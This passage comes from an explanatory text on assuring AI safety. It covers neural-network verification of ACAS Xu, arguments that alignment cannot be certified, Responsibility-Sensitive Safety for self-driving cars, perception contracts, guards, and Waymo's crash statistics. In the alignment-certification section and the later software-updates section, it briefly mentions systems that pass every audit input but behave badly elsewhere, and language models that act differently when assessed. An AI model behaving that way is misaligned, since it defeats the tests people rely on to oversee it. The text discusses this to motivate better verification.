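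Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions. Answering this requires closed-loop verification, which covers the network together with the aircraft it controls. Let s be the positions and speeds of both aircraft, N(s) the network's advisory, and f a model of how the aircraft move, so that the next state is f(s, N(s)). The verifier starts with a set R₀ of possible states. It then calculates a set R₁ containing every state that can follow from R₀, a set R₂ containing every state that can follow from R₁, and so on. If none of these sets includes a collision, no collision can occur during the period they cover.

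This is harder than checking one output. The verifier can rarely calculate the sets exactly, so it makes each one slightly too large, and the excess adds up. After many steps, a set may include a collision that could never happen. The model f also depends on assumptions about how the intruder behaves and how quickly the aircraft responds to an advisory.

An invariant avoids the accumulation and covers runs of any length. The 2025 competition included 12 problems of this kind for simple control tasks, with two to six numbers describing the state. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, proving the required properties in six and refuting them in the other six. It also settled 80 questions about the stability of a simulated drone, although the model of the drone's motion was a small neural network trained to approximate the physics.

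Closed-loop verification has its own competition. EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) lists a report on the latest one, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, also invited researchers interested in guarantees for whole systems built from neural networks. VNN-COMP'26 was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

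Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear conditions, such as those that describe a violation, is NP-complete. Running the network on an input that causes a violation easily confirms it, but finding such an input or ruling one out can be very hard.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a whole list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

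c = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum p + q + (1 − r) is at least 1, so c is 1. If all three are false, the sum and c are both 0. Another part of the network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total is n only if every clause is true. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

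Many networks can be easy to verify despite the theorem, even some that encode puzzles. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all of them.

### Two arguments that alignment cannot be certified

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses the NP-completeness result to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned over an open-ended range of inputs. She proves that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some power of the network's size. A verifier can have any two of these properties, and she gives Reluplex as an example that is sound and complete but not tractable.

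The first part of her argument concerns computation. Verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. She notes that the language models people use cannot do this, because their memory and numerical precision are limited. This part is correct, but it concerns a universal verifier, and three tools answered every competition question about the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

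The other part concerns information, because a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and two networks may give the same outputs on all of them even though only one is aligned. Agarwal's example is a program that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries no input there can't distinguish them.

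This holds for a verifier that sees only outputs, but Reluplex reads the weights. The only weight in this example is θ, so a verifier that reads it just has to compare 0.04 with 0.05. Even without reading θ, a verifier could try the input 0.05, for which the two programs give different outputs. Agarwal derives a minimum number of wrongly rejected programs, but only by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its inputs. Normally people know the specification before they start testing.

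Her point about information still matters for outside auditors who can query a system but can't inspect its weights. For complicated systems, usually no single input settles the question. Her point does not limit proofs like those for ACAS Xu, each of which covers infinitely many inputs.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) makes the even stronger claim that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite question, whether a violation exists, is NP-complete. He assumes that safety means avoiding catastrophe on every possible input and that the system can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large finite set of inputs.

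The flexibility assumption also shows why no fixed audit can catch every unsafe system: a sufficiently flexible system could behave well on every test input and badly on some other input. But which system escapes depends on the audit, just as the program that defeats a verifier depends on the verifier, so we can't yet conclude anything about a given network from this argument. It is still a good reason to keep test inputs secret or to prove properties instead of testing them.

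Yao also argues that the idea of a safety-critical AI system is self-contradictory. People use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but they would need all the rules to make the system safe. ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the first premise, since its engineers already had the rules in a two-gigabyte table and used machine learning to compress it. The argument is more plausible for rules such as "avoid harm", but the obstacle there is specifying the rule, which would remain even if verification were easy.

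### Are trained networks easy cases?

The networks people care about may be hard to verify. Training rewards accurate outputs, and a network may produce them in a way that makes proofs about it very long. No known theorem rules this out for ordinary trained networks.

The successes also come from a favourable selection of problems. In the 2025 competition, the main set contained the problems that at least half of the participants had voted for. Researchers had reduced the number of layers in the transformers before contributing them, and the contributors of networks for databases had simplified them to suit the tools. Even so, the best tool left more than a third of the transformer questions unanswered.

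Developers can make a network easier to verify by choosing certain training methods, and one set of competition problems compared two of these with ordinary training. Developers also find out when a proof attempt fails, because a sound verifier that runs out of time doesn't certify the network. They can then train another network, use a smaller one or, for ACAS Xu, go back to the lookup table that the network was meant to replace.

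## A self-driving car and a proven driving rule

No car can avoid every possible collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway may have other cars on every side and nowhere to go if one swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposed a weaker specification, that a self-driving car should never cause a collision. The researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules interpret the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

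In everyday language, under the rules, a driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on the right of way, and must be careful where visibility is poor and avoid a collision if they can do so without causing another. Proving anything about "recklessly" or "careful" requires defining them first, so most of the work went into definitions.

### The minimum following distance

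Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither ever reverses. The rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car brakes suddenly. The worst case is as follows:

- The front car, travelling at speed u, brakes at its hardest rate B and stops after a distance of u²/(2B).
- The rear car, travelling at speed v, takes a time t to respond. It may even be accelerating during that time, at a rate of up to a, so it covers vt + ½at² and reaches a speed of v + at.
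- The rear car then brakes at its weakest rate b and covers another (v + at)²/(2b) before it stops.

The minimum gap d is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if the result is negative:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Comparing the stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. If b were larger than B, the cars could collide before stopping. For example, suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car gains more than eight metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed.

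The table shows the result when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

| | b = 4 m/s² | b = 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, while responding | 15 m | 15 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 124 m | 248 m |
| Front car, while braking | 56 m | 56 m |
| Minimum gap | 83 m | 207 m |

Suppose the car's software assumes that b is 4 m/s², but the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 m/s². The car keeps a gap of 83 metres. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car hits it at about 80 km/h. The theorem doesn't rule out this crash because it covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s² or more. An assumption can also be false because the front car has unusually good brakes. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car hits it at about 34 km/h.

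More cautious values would make such failures rarer, but they would also make the car less useful. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would raise the minimum gap to 139 metres. Even 83 metres is long by human standards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that human drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres at this speed. They want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. The values could differ between human and robotic drivers, and between dry roads, wet roads and snow.

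### From one moment to the whole journey

The formula applies to a single moment. To cover a whole journey, RSS also specifies how the rear car must respond when the gap becomes too small. After the response time, the car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

The proof is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, no collision occurs. If it becomes too small, the rear car responds, and the calculation above shows that the car either restores a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies again, so the proof covers a journey of any length. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) makes a weaker claim for this approach, that a car will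 not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original rules are written as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, which makes their consequences hard to derive. It supplies a logic of obligations and permissions for them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The model also translates into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so engineers can test the same rule in a simulator.

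A car that follows RSS can consider each nearby car separately. Each one sets a limit on how fast the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit, so twenty nearby cars need only twenty calculations. This works because the designers left out rules that could conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Like seL4's designers, they chose a structure that made the proof easier.

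The remaining rules use the same method. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. A car with a green light must still brake for one stuck in the junction. At a blind corner, a car must allow for vehicles it cannot see, but may assume they are not travelling unreasonably fast.

A car can sometimes avoid a collision even when another driver breaks the rules. Mobileye's web page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in front of the car. The car must swerve into the next lane, even across a lane marking, if it can do so without causing a different collision. The formal version of this rule requires a manoeuvre that would work if the other road user carried on as before. The rule can't guarantee success, because the other road user may do something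 else.

### Blame and harm

A car that follows the rules will not hit another car from behind if its measurements are accurate, it can brake as hard as assumed, and the car in front neither brakes harder than B nor reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow all the rules.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars, a road user is responsible for a collision if they broke the rules. A car that follows the rules is therefore never responsible, but this is true by definition and does not show that the car is rarely in collisions. For example, suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when an approaching car is too close to stop. RSS allows the car to approach the crossing at normal speed, so the car isn't responsible if it hits the pedestrian.

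Sometimes nobody is responsible for a collision. Suppose a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. A blue car has stopped in front of the red car, where the yellow car can't see it. The red car swerves around the blue car at the last moment, and the yellow car, which has no room to swerve, hits the blue car. The yellow car was entitled to assume that the red car would keep a safe distance from anything ahead. The red car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

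The rule for pedestrians also depends on assumed values. If a pedestrian standing in a residential street takes half a second to respond, and can accelerate and slow down at 2 m/s², a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres away. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same values yield only about 5 metres. Many pedestrians, such as small children, will not behave as the model assumes.

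### Manheim's blueprint

In 2024 the researcher David Manheim used RSS in a blueprint for a provably safe car. He was replying to people who think that proofs are useless for systems in the physical world, and he did not claim to solve AI safety in general. The blueprint has four parts:

- A verified kernel runs the car's software and rules out whole classes of programming error.
- RSS defines what counts as driving safely.
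- Engineers establish how often the sensors and other hardware fail, and add spare components to make failures rarer.
- A neural network may drive the car, but a simple verified program checks each of its commands and blocks any that would break the rules.

If all four parts worked, the car would cause a collision only when its hardware failed, and engineers could calculate how often that happens.

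Manheim originally wrote that such cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the proposal, called this obviously false. He objected that the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, that the car might misread the road's layout even with working sensors, and that an obstruction might force it off the road for a few metres. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as pedestrians jumping out in front of the car. He replied that ordinary engineering analysis already deals with slippery roads, and that RSS includes rules for places without marked lanes.

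Habryka was right about the original wording, and his point about friction also seems stronger than Manheim's reply. A failure rate suits a component that wears out at random, but ice can affect every car in a city on the same morning. The proof depends on an estimate of the road's grip made while the car is moving. As for the layout, RSS has rules for car parks and other unmarked areas, but they don't help a car that fails to detect that it is in one.

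Habryka and Manheim also disagreed about whether blame is the right standard. Habryka argued that people care about outcomes, not who was responsible. Manheim answered that if a system counts as safe only when no harm can happen around it, the only safe AI would be one powerful enough to control everyone else. That is a good reason not to demand a proof of zero harm. But a blameless car can still crash often if real drivers frequently brake harder than the rule assumes, so a regulator also needs to know how often that happens.

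Another critic doubted that the guard could work, because it would either restrict the neural network so much that the car drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim thought that for RSS the check mostly involved limiting the car's speed and applying simple formulas to lane changes. This seems right if the guard has the correct position of everything around the car, but those positions usually come from a neural network.

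Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where a car may meet things its designers never thought of. The car must recognise that something is new before it can be cautious about it, and he believes nobody can guarantee that a learned system will do so. The car must also predict how toddlers, dogs, kangaroos and people on newly invented vehicles will move. Manheim agreed with the general claim but said it did not rule out his narrower goal. Similarly, a proof that software has no exploitable bugs is useful even though it won't stop a fraudster from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

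Dietterich also recommended the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who regards safety as something people must actively maintain. After a system enters service, somebody has to watch for near misses, find their causes and change the design. Budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover gradually weaken that work. Manheim considered it important but did not want it to hold up progress on the parts that can be proven. But the proof also depends on maintenance, because worn tyres and brakes reduce b. Somebody has to keep checking that the car can still brake as hard as the proof assumes, just as the owner of an automatic door has to test its sensors every day.

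Dietterich suggested calling the goal "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim adopted the phrase.

### Why perception resists specification

The driving rule is about positions and speeds, but a car receives camera images and radar and laser echoes. We can easily write "whenever a pedestrian is within 50 metres, the perception system reports an object at that position", but to prove that a neural network meets this specification, we would have to describe in terms of pixels every image that such a pedestrian could produce. Nobody can do this, because the pedestrian might be carrying a mattress, wearing a costume, sitting in a wheelchair or standing half behind a van at night. Developers instead train the network on labelled examples, which don't determine what it should do with an image unlike any of them.

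Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that learned perception systems typically lack the requirements and specifications needed for traditional verification. The training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them, which adds its own errors. Proofs of robustness, like those for ACAS Xu, do not make up for the missing specifications, because a network can give the same wrong answer for an image and for every image close to it.

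Perception can fail even when the sensors detect something. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then changed the classification to "other", back to "vehicle", and several more times between the two. At 2.6 seconds before the impact it changed to "bicycle", then to "unknown", and then back to "bicycle". Because of these changes, the tracking software never determined where she was going. A driving rule that needed her course and speed would not have had reliable values for them.

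Simpler specifications may help. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate safety system could keep the car out of a generous box around any object it detects, without identifying the object. They add that it would be hard to give convincing evidence that even this system detects objects accurately.

### Proofs that allow for perception error

A self-driving car's perception does not have to be perfect if engineers know how wrong it can be. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that the computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues developed. They first show that the control system is safe if perception is perfect, then work out how much perception error the vehicle can tolerate. They call this limit a perception contract. The article compares it to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver can obey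 the speed limit by keeping the reading at least 5 below it.

The same idea works for the car's following distance. Suppose the car may misjudge the gap by up to 4 metres and the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s. A front car that seems to be travelling at 30 m/s may be travelling at 29 m/s, which would shorten its stopping distance by about 4 metres. The car therefore needs a measured gap of 83 + 4 + 4 = 91 metres for the original proof to apply.

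The bound has to cover the errors that matter. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 150 metres behind a stationary vehicle. A 5-metre error is only about 3% of that distance, but a sideways error of that size can put the vehicle in the wrong lane. The car must brake at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in the car's lane, but need not brake hard if the vehicle is at the roadside. The researchers therefore measure sideways errors relative to the lanes.

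Extra margin can't make up for a pedestrian the system fails to detect at all. Mitra acknowledges that whether a network stays within its contract is a statistical question. The complete result is therefore a proof that the vehicle is safe when perception errors stay within the bound, together with an estimate of how often they exceed it. That estimate holds only for conditions like those in the tests. According to Quanta Magazine, Mitra's team has applied the method to lane tracking and aircraft landing, and the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing it for landing drones on an aircraft carrier.

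Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target for serious perception errors of one in a billion hours. To avoid having to test for that long, they propose three independent perception systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour. The vote is wrong only if at least two systems are wrong together. If any two fail together with probability at most cp², where c is 1 for independent failures, the three possible pairs give a total of at most 3cp². False alarms, which can cause a car to brake sharply in front of another, add the same amount again:

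P(serious error) ≤ 6cp²

If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the result is six in ten billion, which meets the target. Engineers could then test each system for around 100,000 hours instead of testing them all together for a billion hours.

The weakness is the assumption that c is small. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly confirm that failures are independent, and that some scenes are hard for every system. If c were 1,000, the error rate could be 600 times the target. Any two systems would still miss the same danger no more than once in ten million hours, so a test of 100,000 hours would probably not reveal the problem. Using several kinds of sensor is still worthwhile, but the billion-hour figure depends on an assumption that is almost as hard to test as the figure itself.

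### Guards and operating conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust learned components as little as possible and to surround them with guards. The best guards don't use machine learning even to perceive their surroundings. For example, an AI may fly a drone freely while a conventional navigation system checks the drone's position and takes over if the drone leaves a permitted area. An industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses guards of this kind.

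A car is harder to guard. If the guard checks the AI's commands against the AI's own picture of the road, neither will detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. A guard with its own simple radar avoids this problem, but it can do little except brake, and braking is not always safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a second system tries to keep the reactor within safe limits before a third shuts it down. In a car, the main AI might see an object ahead, take it for a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would treat the object as an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A separate AI dedicated to safety could have changed lanes earlier. Nobody could prove that this middle layer always works, but the assurance would come from the emergency system. The middle layer would only have to make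 emergency stops rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate.

Designers can also restrict where the car operates. Motorways and traffic jams are easier than city streets, and a shuttle bus on its own track hardly needs to recognise pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operating conditions more finely and giving each part its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard might use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might look further ahead with cameras and reduce the car's speed. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and choose the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without machine learning, though a mistake would select the wrong guard.

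### Later uses and regulation

Researchers have continued to develop RSS. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logical foundations, cites a software library for the rules, a version that accounts for uncertain perception, and a study that calibrates the values with recordings of real driving. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts the rules to cars with human drivers, so that the car brakes preventively when its driver gets too close. Its mathematical guarantee again applies only when everyone follows the rules.

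In slides that NIST, the American standards agency, has posted online, advocates of RSS propose it to regulators as a benchmark that does not depend on any particular technology. A regulator who adopted it would still have to decide how much caution to require by choosing the values of t, a, b and B.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that the American road safety regulator had recently finalised a rule requiring a simpler guard, automatic emergency braking, on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The rule does not require a proof. The American Automobile Association tested existing systems, which meet a lower, voluntary standard, and found that they were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent collisions with cars crossing at intersections.

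## A self-driving car and its driving record

Nobody can prove that a self-driving car's perception works, but people can count how often the car crashes. The count reflects bad perception, worn tyres and careless drivers in other cars without anyone having to model them. It can include every crash, whoever was to blame, but it can only show that crashes are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The probability that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is

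(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

The chance of a clean record over n miles falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean record of n miles would occur less than one time in 20. So after n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit on the failure rate of the Paris platform doors came from the same rule.

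Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

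The human rate changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and by 2024 it was a little higher than in 2013. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a newspaper article that puts deaths in 2024 at more than 39,000, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three requires about 246 million miles.

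These figures are minimums, because they assume that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement from 3/p to 4.7/p, or about 390 million miles at the 2024 rate, and a second raises it to 6.3/p, or about 520 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to answer harder questions. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week.

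| What the miles would show about deaths | Miles | 100 cars | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than 1.09 (if nobody dies) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | over 50 years |

The last row looks hopeless mainly because a 20% improvement is small. If the cars instead killed people at a fifth of the human rate, they would have about an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths in 520 million miles. That few deaths would be enough to show that they are safer than human drivers.

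### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The human benchmark comes from police reports and covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by district.

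The counts in this table follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

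The difference in injury crashes is far too large to be due to chance. The most debatable part of the benchmark is Waymo's upward correction of the human figure, which allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that American drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The evidence on serious injuries differs between cities. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in three of them, so the rule of three applies there. Rates here are crashes per million miles.

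| City | Waymo's miles | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but only the Los Angeles and Austin records show that they do better than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, so a car no safer than a human driver could easily have had none.

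Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is below the national rate. Waymo acknowledges this, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. If there were none, the upper limit on the cars' death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national rate. If there was one, the limit would be about 1.7, which is above it. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads where these cars did not drive. If the rate for city streets is lower, even more miles would be needed to show that the cars are safer.

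### Objections to the comparison

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the data, which come from crash reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. But Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

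The injury comparison may be biased because a robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. The breakdown by crash type supports this. Human drivers would have had about 54 single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, while Waymo had none.

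The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. A comparison with sober people in new cars would be harder to pass, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re came closest, using insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. So the age of the cars explains little of the difference, though Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, which was still in peer review when Waymo cited it.

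The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than in the benchmark. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of Waymo's total, were only 48% less frequent.

A more basic objection is to using averages at all. Schneier quotes a writer whose book on driverless cars is forthcoming, who argues that regulators would halt a drug trial after as many deaths as these vehicles have caused, and that it is no defence to say people would have died anyway. But a drug trial also compares deaths among patients who take the drug with deaths among those who don't, so a statistical comparison is the right way to decide whether the cars do more good than harm. The writer's call for investigations is stronger, because an average cannot show why a particular crash happened or whether the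 same fault will cause another.

### School buses

In autumn 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes a car in Austin that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

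The cause was a rule, sensible in other situations, against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo had designed the software to follow it, according to the company's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. A car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the way, and start moving again. Waymo had installed a correction by 17 November, and in December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

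The violations continued. By late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 and the Atlanta schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). At least one had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investagated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal investigators' findings that, on 12 January, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

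In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time.

None of this affected the crash figures, because Waymo knew of no collision caused by the fault. The behaviour was clearly likely to kill a child eventually, but a regulator who looked only at injuries per million miles would have had no reason to act.

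Counting a narrower kind of event can help. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the fleet could record 3,000 encounters within weeks. If none involved a violation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in 1,000. The rule "never pass a school bus whose stop arm is out" is also easy to write down, and a guard, a simple program that enforced it, would have overruled the faulty decision to move off. The guard would not have helped on 12 January if it had relied on the assistant's answer.

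A crash that is counted in the statistics can also need interpretation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The model seems to assume that the human driver would also have started at 17 miles per hour, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly. NHTSA is also asking how the cars should behave near schools when children are arriving.

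### Software updates and new cities

A driving record supports a forecast only if the future resembles the past. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes, puts the condition as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". For a car this means the same software and sensors on the same kinds of road, in the same weather and traffic. (It also means that the car drives the same way whether or not anyone is assessing it, which is a safer assumption for cars than for some language models.)

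Waymo's software changes often. The December recall covered versions released from 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, and the correction followed within two weeks. The company's headline figures combine all versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. Suppose a version stays in use for ten weeks and drives 40 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate. Waymo would have replaced the version long before anyone could show that it was safe in this respect.

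More common events can be assessed sooner. Waymo had published the same figures three months earlier, for 220.6 million miles, so subtracting them from the new totals gives the figures for the 50.7 million miles driven from April to June 2026. Waymo's cars had about 27 injury crashes in those miles, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. Chance could explain that improvement, but the rate is clearly still far below the human rate of 3.77. The cumulative count of serious crashes did not rise, which puts the rate for those three months below 0.06 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Later reports could still change these counts.

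Using the driving record as evidence also assumes that the miles are independent. They are not fully independent, because every Waymo car with the same software has the same faults, while human drivers make different mistakes. A bad update could cause many crashes in a single day, and even a long record of earlier versions would not show the problem beforehand.

It is similarly uncertain how well the record applies to new places. In July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon operate without human drivers in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. It is also preparing to drive on freeways in Dallas and to open in London, Munich and Singapore. In the five cities with published figures, its injury crash rate varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate varied from 1.95 to 6.71. That is a fair reason to expect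 a similar Waymo rate in San Diego, but a weaker one in Denver, because the five cities have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) notes that the record comes entirely from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

### Using earlier evidence

Strictly applied, the rule of three doesn't count miles driven by earlier versions of the software when assessing a new one. That seems too harsh, since most updates change only part of the software. Bayesian statistics provides a way to include the earlier miles. Analysts use that evidence to assign a probability to each hypothesis about the new version's safety, then revise the probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted the new version's driving record.

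For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a new version is as good as the last one, with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. They give a 10% probability to a hidden fault that makes it as bad as human drivers, with 0.21. The version then drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. A good version would do this with probability e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%, and a faulty one with probability e⁻²·¹, or about 12%. The revised probability of the fault is

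(0.1 × 0.12) ÷ (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 1.5%.

The rule of three applied to the same 10 million miles gives a limit of 0.3, which is too high to rule out a car worse than human drivers. So the conclusion depends mostly on the earlier evidence, and it is only as reliable as the engineers' starting estimate of 90%. If they had started at 50%, they would still put the probability of the fault at about 12%. The calculation also considers only two possibilities, and neither is a fault that matters only around school buses. Driving 10 million miles during the summer holidays would reveal little about such a fault.

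### One failure in a billion hours

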